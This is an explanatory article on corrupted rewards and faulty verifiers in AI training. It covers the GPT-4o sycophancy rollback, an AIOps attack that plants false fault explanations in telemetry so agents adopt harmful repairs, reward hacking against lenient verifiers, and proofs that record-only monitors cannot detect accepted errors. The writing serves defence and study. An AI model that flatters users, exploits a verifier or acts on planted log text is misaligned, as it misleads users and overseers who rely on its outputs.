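OpenAI often tests small changes separately and then combines them into one update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a reward based on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw memory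 make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The problem therefore came from the balance between several rewards, and reviewing each change separately did not reveal it.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a candidate model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, and A/B tests on a small number of users were also favourable. However, none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

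Expert testers also talk to each candidate model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Some testers still raised doubts, but OpenAI trusted its favourable measurements over them. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, copied to its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A flattering answer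 can earn an immediate thumbs-up, while the harm from constant agreement may appear only after many conversations.

The other signals would have helped little. The ratings came from real users, the engineers had authorised the new reward, and every file would have matched its hash. A test of the model's answers would have detected a change that OpenAI already knew it had made. The fault surfaced within days because it affected everyday conversations. A fault confined to rare requests could have lasted much longer.

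OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat faulty behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions. Doing so would have helped in April 2025, but it works only if testers encounter the faulty behaviour and recognise it.

### Post-mortems from 2026

OpenAI's account of the goblins is the closest later parallel, since it also describes a misdirected reward. Once staff knew which words to count, the logs of ChatGPT's answers showed those words becoming less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in mid-March 2026, then more common again in GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for mentions of creatures, but too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they started testing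 that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained for about a month that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three separate product changes and says the company had fixed them all by 20 April. The API was unaffected, so tests of its answers would not have detected the decline. None of the three changes was a fault in a reward, but they show how ordinary monitoring can miss a drop in quality.

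According to InfoQ (2026), neither Anthropic's internal use of the tool nor its evaluations caught any of the three problems. Staff were using different builds from the public, and one bug appeared only in sessions that had gone stale. The evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by changes to the system prompt. A drop of that size is also easy to mistake for chance, because the score of a model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

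Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public builds, run broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and release changes gradually. Customers can also hold useful evidence. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an independent audit based on 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. An intruder who altered the provider's logs would not automatically have access to files like these.

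User complaints are a slow signal, however. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes earlier bugs in the systems that run Claude. The first complaints came in early August 2025, but they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback until late that month, when they became more frequent and persistent. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

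### Telemetry that outsiders can write to

Intruders can alter logs, but outsiders can also add to them without breaking in, because software often copies part of a failed request into its error log. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, studies what happens when an AI agent reads such logs. AIOps is the use of AI to run computer systems, with agents that examine telemetry, diagnose faults, and recommend or carry out repairs. An attacker can use the telemetry to plant a false explanation of a fault and suggest a harmful repair.

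In 180 trials on three simulated online services, the agents chose the attacker's repair 90% of the time on average (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Newer models have since overtaken both, so these figures may overstate the current risk. Ordinary prompt injections all failed in the setting where the main attack had worked best. An agent looking for the cause of a fault seems more easily misled by a plausible cause than by a command.

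These agents did not learn from rewards, but an operator might well ask a similar agent to investigate suspicious rewards. An attacker could then plant an innocent explanation in the logs. Pasquini and colleagues also cite Molina-Markham and others, who had earlier misled a reinforcement-learning network defence system by tampering with its telemetry. In that case the attacker already had extensive access to the system.

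Pasquini and colleagues' proposed defence, AIOpsShield, relies on the regular structure of telemetry. Before deploying the agent, the operator sends a harmless marker through the system's public inputs and searches the logs for it to identify the fields that outsiders can write to. Whenever the agent requests a log, the defence replaces the contents of those fields with neutral placeholders. The same content always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one browser caused many errors. Human investigators can still read the original text.

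In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, the defence blocked the attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance. It can only mask the fields that the initial search finds, so attackers can still exploit any input the search misses. The researchers also recommend that people check the automatically generated rules for recognising each type of log entry.

Masking text from outsiders works as a defence because an agent seldom needs that text to diagnose a fault. But a system that learns from clicks or ratings needs outsiders' input, and masking it would remove the reward. An operator can mask any comments that accompany the ratings, but has to judge the answers independently to find out whether the ratings reward good ones.

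## How can the reward function itself be tested?

An operator can test a reward function with a known-answer probe, which gives it answers whose quality is already known. If engineers run a set of code tests on ten correct programs and ten wrong ones, the tests should pass only the correct ones. The news service could have a script open article A and click on it, then check the log for a 1. A 0 would reveal a reversed rule, even if the edit was in a settings file that nobody had hashed.

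Probes often find faults that no attacker planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which some program repairs known to be wrong still passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In another study, Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, accepted answers that were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average.

### Probing a customer's reward function

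Probes are especially useful to a tester who can't read the reward function's code, such as a provider that sells reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and a reward function, which runs on the customer's own machines, so the provider sees only the scores the function returns. The provider's model writes responses, the function scores them, and the provider trains the model on the scores. If the function favours harmful responses, this training can undo the model's safety training, whether or not the customer intended it.

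Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, propose a defence for the provider. Before the service starts, the provider trains a separate model to give harmful responses. During the customer's training, the provider swaps some of the responses in a group for responses from this model (the bait) without telling the customer which ones they are. It then computes the reward divergence:

δ = mean reward of the bait − mean reward of the other responses.

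If δ is zero or positive, the provider treats the reward function as harmful for that group.

Suppose the instruction is harmful and the group has eight responses, two of them bait. The bait responses score 9 and 7, a mean of 8. The model's own six responses score 0, 1, 0, 2, 0 and 3, a mean of 1. The divergence is 7, which triggers the alarm. A reward function that rewarded safety would score the bait low and refusals high, making the divergence negative.

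After an alarm, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group and trains only on the model's own responses. The response that scored 3 now has a reward of −3, the lowest of the six, so training pushes the model away from it.

The same rule causes false alarms on ordinary tasks. Suppose a number puzzle gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the bait always scores 0. If the model solves the puzzle in one of its six attempts, the divergence is −1/6 and there is no alarm. If it fails every time, the divergence is 0 and the alarm goes off, although the customer has done nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues saw false alarms on up to 75% of ordinary groups early in training, when the model solved almost nothing.

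Those alarms did little damage because reversing all-zero rewards changes nothing, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. But all three ordinary tasks in the experiments used fixed rules to compare answers with the correct ones. If a customer graded answers on a sliding scale, a false alarm could reverse real differences in quality and teach the model to do the task worse.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on missed detections. If n of the G responses are bait, the probability of missing a harmful reward function is at most

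2 exp( −min(n, G − n) × β² / (2C²) ).

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and C, and that a harmful reward function produces a positive average divergence β. In the experiments, bait mostly scored between 6 and 10 and the model's own responses between 0 and 2, so β = 7 and C = 10 are reasonable values. With 6 bait responses out of 24, the upper limit on the miss rate is then 46%. With 12 it is 11%, and with 1 it exceeds 100%, so it provides no information. The measured miss rate with 6 bait responses stayed below 10% throughout training, far below the 46% limit.

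The proof's weak point is its assumption that β is positive. A reward function that favours insecure programs, or praise for one company, may give no extra reward to the harmful responses that the provider's bait model writes. The proof then doesn't apply, and the alarm may not go off. Like any known-answer probe, Bait finds only the faults that its examples trigger.

To measure the effects, Huang and colleagues mixed harmful instructions into three ordinary tasks, so that about a fifth of the total was harmful. A separate language model scored the trained models for harmfulness, with higher scores meaning more harmful.

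| Ordinary task | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints (number puzzles) | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

The puzzle model scored 6.75 for harmfulness before the training, so Bait prevented almost all of the damage there. The other two results are less certain. The WebShop score of 22.0 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 14, so the defence probably worked much better in some runs than in others. The models were small, with 3 billion parameters for the puzzles and 1.5 billion for the other two tasks. Bait increased training time by 3.8% and graphics memory use by 47%.

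Huang and colleagues also tested a customer who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. Missed detections rose to about 30%, but with six bait responses in each group the model became no more harmful. With only one bait response per group, its harmfulness score was 13.7 instead of 6.1. They tested only one method of evasion, so a better one may exist.

### Comparing verifiers with an exact judge

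Bait shows only whether one set of responses scores higher than another. To measure how wrong a reward function is, a tester needs the correct score for every answer, which is rarely available. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute that score.

The task concerns access rules, which allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and the role of the user. A language model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Since there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a program can work out exactly which ones determine any decision. The exact judge combines two measures: precision (P), the share of cited features that matter, and recall (R), the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. The score is

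2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for a wrong decision or too many words. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites just those three scores 1. If it cites eight features, including the three, its recall is still 1 but its precision is 3/8, and its score drops to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven faulty verifiers, each wrong at one stage of the scoring, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each. The exact judge also scored every response, but its scores didn't affect the training. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start.

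| Verifier | What is wrong with it | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact judge | Nothing | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Measures recall but not precision | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Noisy extraction | Misreads whether a feature was cited 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
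| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 2.3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to read the explanation | 9.0% | 0.865 |

Two scores in the last column mean two training runs. Selection error is the probability that a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. Arunkumar and colleagues measured it without training a model, by scoring generated explanations of known quality, so this too was a known-answer probe. (The figure for the language-model judge comes from a different set of explanations.)

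The sufficiency verifier did the most damage. It gives the maximum score whenever the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to cite nearly every feature. In the first run, the verifier's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The outcome-only verifier was harmful for another reason. Almost every explanation soon stated the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The verifier with outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though removing one particular rule changes 10% of all decisions. It gave many wrong scores but still mostly ranked explanations correctly, and this kind of training depends much more on the ranking than on the scores.

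Verifiers that were too generous on average did more harm than those that were too strict. In the main set of runs, the loss of true score was roughly

k × selection error × share of training steps with unequal rewards,

where k was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and unequal rewards on 60% of steps, a generous verifier would cost 0.22 points and a strict one 0.09. A generous verifier gives high marks for something the model can easily do more of, such as adding irrelevant features, and training then pursues it. A strict verifier withholds marks from some good explanations. This slows learning, but doesn't reward any particular bad habit.

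The size of this difference is uncertain. The ratio of the two k values was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and a second model, the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier also did much less damage in the repeat, a loss of between 0.017 and 0.096 points compared with 0.218 in the main runs, and the researchers could not explain why.

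They also cite a contrary result by Mitsuhashi and others, who found that rejecting correct answers to school mathematics problems did more harm than accepting wrong ones. The errors in that experiment were random, so the model could not learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies supports this explanation. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Operators should therefore probe mainly with wrong answers that the model could easily learn to produce.

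A verifier that passes before training may also fail later, because it will have to judge different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Operators would need to repeat the probes with answers from the current model.

### Checking a sample of rewards

For most tasks, the closest thing to an exact judge is a careful person, who can check only a small sample. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how large that sample must be for a bandit. The learner can verify a limited number of rewards through a secure channel or an audit. The attacker sees every choice and reward, and can change any reward except the verified ones.

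Their simplest method has two phases. The news service first tries both articles and verifies every reward, until the chance of being wrong about which is better is at most 1 in T, where T is the total number of visits. It then shows the better article on all remaining visits and ignores their rewards, so the attacker's changes to them have no effect. The number of verified rewards is on average at most a constant times

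ln(T) / (difference between the articles)².

If 60% of readers finish A and 50% finish B, the number of checks needed over T = 1,000,000 visits is ln(T) / 0.1², or about 1,400, times a constant. Even if the constant were 10, the service would have to verify only 1.4% of its visits. For ten million visits, the figure before the constant rises only to about 1,600. If the finish rates differed by 0.02 instead of 0.1, the service would need 25 times as many checks. Rangi and colleagues prove that the number of checks must grow at least about as fast as ln(T), because with fewer, some attack can make the learner lose more than a good bandit algorithm normally would.

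Ignoring later rewards is safe only if readers' tastes don't change. Rangi and colleagues also give a method that keeps exploring and needs a similar number of checks, but it too assumes that each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution.

A fixed budget gives a weaker guarantee. With N checks, K options and an unlimited attacker, there is always some set of rewards for which the learner loses at least a constant times

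T × √(K/N).

For two articles, a million visits and 20,000 checks, that is 10,000 finished readings times the constant. Halving that total takes four times as many checks. This result is less favourable because it allows for options too similar to tell apart within the budget of checks.

Experiments with language models are also less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model had learned to exploit a faulty verifier. In some cases, using a trusted judge on every tenth training step only turned a permanent plateau into a delay, and the researchers had to use it on every second step to prevent a complete collapse. A language model may need so many more checks than a news service because it can keep finding new answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, whereas a news service chooses among a few articles. Which answers people check also matters. In another study, buying labels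 for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers targeted the problems, but not if they chose them at random.

Spot checks can also reveal tampering directly if the operator compares each verified reward with the one in the log. If a share p of the logged rewards is wrong, n random checks find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an attacker deletes a quarter of the finished readings of A. If 60% of readers finish, 15% of A's records are wrong, and checking 20 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The homogeneity test would be unlikely to detect this attack at any point if the attack began with the first visit. But if the attacker changes only one record in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

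The problems a check can find also depend on what it verifies. Confirming that a click happened won't expose a script that clicks on articles. To check the reward for a chatbot's answers, the operator needs audit labels, which are judgements of correctness that don't rely on that reward.

All of this assumes that the attacker can't alter the verified rewards. If the attacker can, the two-phase method is easy to defeat, because the service bases its whole decision on a small sample. Lowering A's verified average by a little over 0.1 would make the service choose B permanently. Comparing the verified rewards with the log wouldn't reveal the tampering if the attacker altered both in the same way.

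### When any source may be corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what a learner can do when it has no reward it can trust. Each state s has a true reward, but the learner observes

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s),

where C_s stands for whatever the corruption does in that state. The cause may be an attacker, a software bug or a broken sensor. They prove that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every learner's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

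The proof pairs each possible world with a second one in which every true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r. The second world's rewards are corrupted so that the learner makes the same observations in both worlds. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and behavior that does well in one does badly in the other.

Suppose the news service observes a reward of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. These observations may be right, or the true rewards may be the mirror image, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, which would make B better. Always showing A loses nothing in the first case and 0.1 per visit in the second, while always showing B loses 0.1 per visit in the first and nothing in the second. Choosing by coin toss loses an average of 0.05 per visit in either case. This is the smallest worst-case loss any policy can achieve, and half the loss from always choosing wrongly.

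Limiting the number of corrupt states may not help. Everitt and colleagues construct tasks in which at most two states are corrupt, yet even a learner that allows for corruption can do nearly as badly as possible. With ten states at risk of corruption, it can fall short of the best policy by 0.9 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens because the learner finds out a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing it sees elsewhere contradicts a falsely high reward.

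A learner can do better if it also gets information about a state's reward while it is in other states, for example from people who evaluate recordings of earlier situations. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, where at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. This rules out only true rewards of 1 and 0, which would make both observations false, and leaves three possibilities. If the learner can instead observe both rewards from either state, and sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second each time, these must be the true rewards, because any other pair would mean that both states were corrupt.

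If the two sets of observations differ, one of the states is corrupt, but the learner can't tell which. With a third source, it could identify the corrupt state by majority vote. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the learner can recover every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a laboratory might be a safe state.

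An operator could apply this by running three separate scoring servers that each rescore a sample of the others' records. If an intruder controlled one server, the other two would outvote it, and the disagreement would show which server to investigate, but an intruder who controlled two would win the vote. Editing a program that all three servers share would change every score in the same way and cause no disagreement. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that, without a limit on how many states are corrupt, a learner can't distinguish consistent corruption everywhere from no corruption at all.

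Sources can also share errors when no one has tampered with them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading language models used as judges. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Limiting the damage without detecting it

An operator with no trustworthy check can still choose a policy that does tolerably well whether or not someone has changed the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues design such policies for one type of attacker, who makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts a target policy ahead of all others by a chosen margin. A defender who knows the attacker works this way can infer which true rewards could have produced the observed ones.

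Suppose the news service observes 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and suspects an attack with a margin of 0.1. The smallest such change, measured as a straight-line distance, lowers A and raises B by the same amount x, so the true rewards are 0.5 + x and 0.6 − x. If the service shows A with probability q, its true average reward is

q(0.5 + x) + (1 − q)(0.6 − x) = observed average + x(2q − 1).

When q is at least ½, the last term can't be negative, so the true average is at least as high as the observed one. The best choice under that restriction is q = ½, which guarantees an average of 0.55 for any x. Always showing B would give an average of 0.6 − x, which could be far lower.

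A robustness certificate is a proof that performance won't fall below a stated level if certain assumptions hold. In Banihashem and colleagues' four-state example, the attack lowered the true score from 0.34 to −0.42. The defence policy scored 0.03, recovering more than half of the loss.

The defence reduces performance when there is no attack. If B really is better, tossing a coin gives an average reward of 0.55 per visit instead of 0.6. The operator could avoid this loss by assuming that an attacker would use a margin of at most 0.05. The service would then treat the observed lead of 0.1 as genuine and always show B, but if an attack had produced that lead, the defence would provide no protection. The operator can see the size of the lead but not its cause. An attacker who anticipates the defence can also choose a larger margin, although this requires bigger changes to the rewards.

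The certificate compares a policy's true score with its observed score, not with the score of the attacker's policy, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence can sometimes do worse than the policy the attacker wanted. The defence also relies on finding alternatives that trail that policy by exactly the attacker's margin, so random noise added to the rewards after the attack makes it less effective.

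Everitt and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution called quantilisation, in which the system picks at random from many high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose 100 articles have good scores, but an attacker has forged the highest score. A service that always shows the top article will show the forged one every time, while a service that picks at random from the 100 will show it 1% of the time. The drawback is that readers get an average article from that group instead of the best one. The method works only if good options far outnumber corrupt ones, so it offers little protection against an intruder who edits the rule that scores all 100.

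## Why can different objectives leave the same record?

The checks on reward functions described so far all used outside information, such as answers of known quality, a careful person or a second scoring server. An operator would rather find a bad objective using existing records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when a verifier supplies the rewards, even a complete training record may not be enough to reveal one. Other researchers have shown that a system's behaviour is also compatible with many different rewards.

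### When the verifier is the only judge

Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and one task is to find the largest number in a list. The verifier runs a single test, on the list 3, 9, 5. One of the model's answers returns the largest number, and another returns the middle item. Both return 9, so both pass and earn a reward of 1. The second answer is an accepted error, meaning a wrong answer that the verifier passes.

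Moya and colleagues start from four premises:

- The verifier, the mix of tasks and the standard of correctness stay the same throughout training.
- The verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepted errors.
- The record may contain every task, answer and verdict, the model's weights, and anything an engineer can calculate from these. It contains no other information about which answers are correct.
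- Training depends only on this record and on chance.

Two cases can leave identical records even if every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. If both cases have the same starting model, verifier and random choices, the model meets the same first task and gives the same answer. The verifier then returns the same verdict, and training makes the same change to the weights. The second step therefore starts from the same model in both cases, as does every later step, so the records are identical however long training lasts. If the random choices vary, the records still have the same probability distribution.

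A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise an alarm equally often whether or not a run contains accepted errors. If it flags 90% of the runs with accepted errors, it also flags 90% of the runs without them. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so an alarm is not evidence of accepted errors.

The table adds a third case, in which the two answers swap roles.

| | Verdict | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
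|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (returns the largest number) | Pass | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Answer 2 (returns the middle item) | Pass | Right | Wrong | Right |
| What the operator should want | | No change | Answer 2 becomes rarer | Answer 1 becomes rarer |

All three cases are possible given the monitor's evidence, because under the premises it can judge correctness only by the verdicts. Case 3 looks absurd to readers because they know that the task asks for the largest number, but the monitor cannot use that knowledge.

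Even if the operator learns that the model makes accepted errors, which rules out Case 1, the monitor still can't identify them. Any prediction it makes about Answer 1 will be right in one of the two remaining cases and wrong in the other. If it guesses at random, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so one of them must be at least ½.

An operator might try the weaker goal of making accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. Moya and colleagues call this selective control, and prove that no method using only the record can guarantee it. In Case 2, the method must make Answer 2 rarer but not Answer 1, and in Case 3 it must do the reverse. Both cases leave the same record, so the method makes the same change to the model in each and fails in at least one.

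This result also applies to the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the penalty contains no information about which direction is better. It can even do harm if the model has correctly learned to prefer Answer 1, since pulling the model back towards its starting point makes the wrong answer more common again.

### What a rising reward can hide

The verifier rewards right answers and accepted errors equally, so which of them training favours depends partly on the model's existing habits. In Moya and colleagues' simplest example, the model chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. Training pushes each accepted answer up in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If the error starts out more common than the correct answer, its share of the accepted answers grows.

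They also simulated a simple learner whose answers passed two-thirds of the time at the start. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at first, correctness rose. At 30%, it rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The reward rose in all three simulations, so a rising reward curve did not show whether correctness was rising or falling.

A test on a language model had a similar result. Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the task of replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits. If the rules are 1 → 12 and 2 → 21, for example, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier checked only the last two of the answer's twelve digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying it.

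Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending. The verifier then accepted 69.5% of the model's answers to test questions, and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct. These figures are averages over five runs, and acceptance rose and accuracy fell in every run. An operator who saw only the acceptance rate would have thought the training had almost completely succeeded.

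The experiment made copying easy, since the model had already practised it and every prompt offered a hint to copy. It shows what can happen when a shortcut is available, but doesn't measure how often real training goes wrong in this way.

### Correcting the model with audit labels

An audit label supplies the missing information. If a person checks Answer 2 and finds it wrong, Cases 1 and 3 are impossible and only Case 2 remains.

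Moya and colleagues use such labels to correct the model during training. After each batch of answers, they use the audited errors to estimate which small change to the weights would make accepted errors more common, and then move the weights the opposite way. If they audit only a quarter of the accepted answers, they count each error four times to account for errors in the answers they didn't check.

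This step can have a side effect. The same weights produce right and wrong answers, so a push against the errors may also make right answers rarer. To prevent this, the researchers first remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Since the verifier accepts every correct answer,

share accepted = share correct + share accepted but wrong.

If a small correction lowers the share accepted but wrong without changing the share accepted, it raises the share correct by the same amount. The ordinary training step may still be pushing the model towards errors, so the correction has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

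The table shows results for the digit task after 20 rounds. The last column is for a simpler version of the correction, without the adjustment that protects the acceptance rate.

| Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct | Correct with the simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.2% | Not applicable |
| A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| Half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

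The acceptance rates are almost the same in every row, although one model is nearly always wrong and the others are nearly always right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers averaged 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The small differences between the audited rows mean little, because results varied by several points from one run to the next. Protecting the acceptance rate did not improve the final result, but reached it sooner. After five rounds, 85.0% of answers to a separate set of questions were correct, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version.

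So few labels were enough partly because more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and almost any small set of audits would have included some errors. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 were wrong, 72 random audits would have about a 7% chance of finding an error. The labels were also always right, because a program could work out the correct answer. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete audits and inaccurate labels can weaken the correction.

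### A monitor that understands the task

The third premise, that the record contains no other information about correctness, is the most open to challenge. In the digit task, every prompt states the replacement rules. Anyone who checked ten of the final model's answers against those rules would probably find all ten wrong. The log therefore contained enough information to expose the problem to a reader who knew that correct answers follow the rules.

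Moya and colleagues accept this point. Their results concern guarantees that hold for every possible standard of correctness, and they state that a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. The proof no longer applies if knowledge of the task rules out the cases it relies on.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that monitors that read a system's answers must fail. A programmer who reads Answer 2 can see that it returns the middle item. A language model that reviews code can often see this too, because it learned from other sources what "largest" means. Experiments are needed to measure how reliable such a reviewer is, since it may be wrong about the subject or miss the same errors as the verifier.

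The theorem does apply to a dashboard that shows only acceptance rates, reward curves and the size of the weight updates. Some automatic monitors are intermediate cases. One method that Moya and colleagues mention measures how much reasoning a model needs before its answer passes the verifier. This method also relies on outside knowledge, because it assumes that cheating takes less reasoning than honest work. Its alarm is informative only to the extent that this assumption is true for the task.

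Outside knowledge is weakest when answers are hard for people to judge. A reviewer can quickly check a short program, but may be unable to tell whether a long mathematical proof is sound or whether medical advice will turn out well. For such tasks, a monitor that reads every answer may still have little information beyond the verdicts.

### From a faulty verifier to a poisoned one

Moya and colleagues assume an imperfect verifier and do not consider an attacker who corrupts one, so extending their result to reward poisoning is an inference, though a fairly direct one. The proof requires the verifier to stay the same during training but does not depend on why it makes errors. If an intruder replaces the verifier before training starts and then leaves it alone, the record will be the same as if the owner had wanted exactly the answers that the new verifier accepts. An intruder's verifier might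 also reject correct answers, which the second premise excludes, but the researchers point out that allowing this only adds possible cases, so there is still no guarantee.

The same reasoning appears in research on attacks against physical systems such as power grids. If two situations produce identical sensor readings, no monitor that uses only those readings can tell them apart. Defenders of a power grid can learn more by using a model of how the grid works to identify which attacks would cause physical harm. A reviewer who understands the task has a similar advantage.

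If the intruder changes the verifier halfway through training, the theorem's first premise fails, and a statistical test may detect a shift in the rewards. Operators also have information outside the record as the theorem defines it, and using that information does not contradict the theorem. The hash of an approved verifier can show that someone has replaced the file, and a known-answer probe can show that the verifier passes a wrong program.

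### What behaviour reveals about the reward

So far, the operator could see which answers earned a reward but not whether they deserved it. In other cases, the operator has no reliable record of the rewards, perhaps because the company bought a finished model without its training records or because an intruder may have rewritten the reward log. The operator could then try to infer the objective from the system's behavior. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning and use it mainly to infer what people want from how they act.

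Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an observer could learn under ideal conditions. Their argument assumes that:

- the observer has unlimited data, and so knows exactly how often the system takes each action in each state;
- the observer knows the environment's dynamics, meaning the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the discount γ that the system applies to later rewards;
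- the observer knows the rule that connects the system's reward to its behaviour.

Several reward functions usually fit the same data equally well, so the reward is only partially identifiable. The research behind this result was not about attackers, but the same mathematics applies when an operator is watching a suspect system.

One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for any state where the task ends. The new reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

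R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the news service can send a reader from the home page to either the sport page or the politics page, after which the visit ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The original reward is 0 for sending the reader to sport and 1 when the visit ends there. For politics, the two rewards are 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose also that the sport page has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0.

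| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home page to sport | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Sport to end of visit | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Home page to politics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Politics to end of visit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The original reward for sport comes when the reader finishes, and the shaped reward comes when the reader arrives. The sport route is worth 0.9 under both rewards (0 + 0.9 × 1 originally, and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 after shaping), and the politics route is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 under both. Sport therefore leads by the same margin, and nobody could tell from the service's choices which reward it had learned from.

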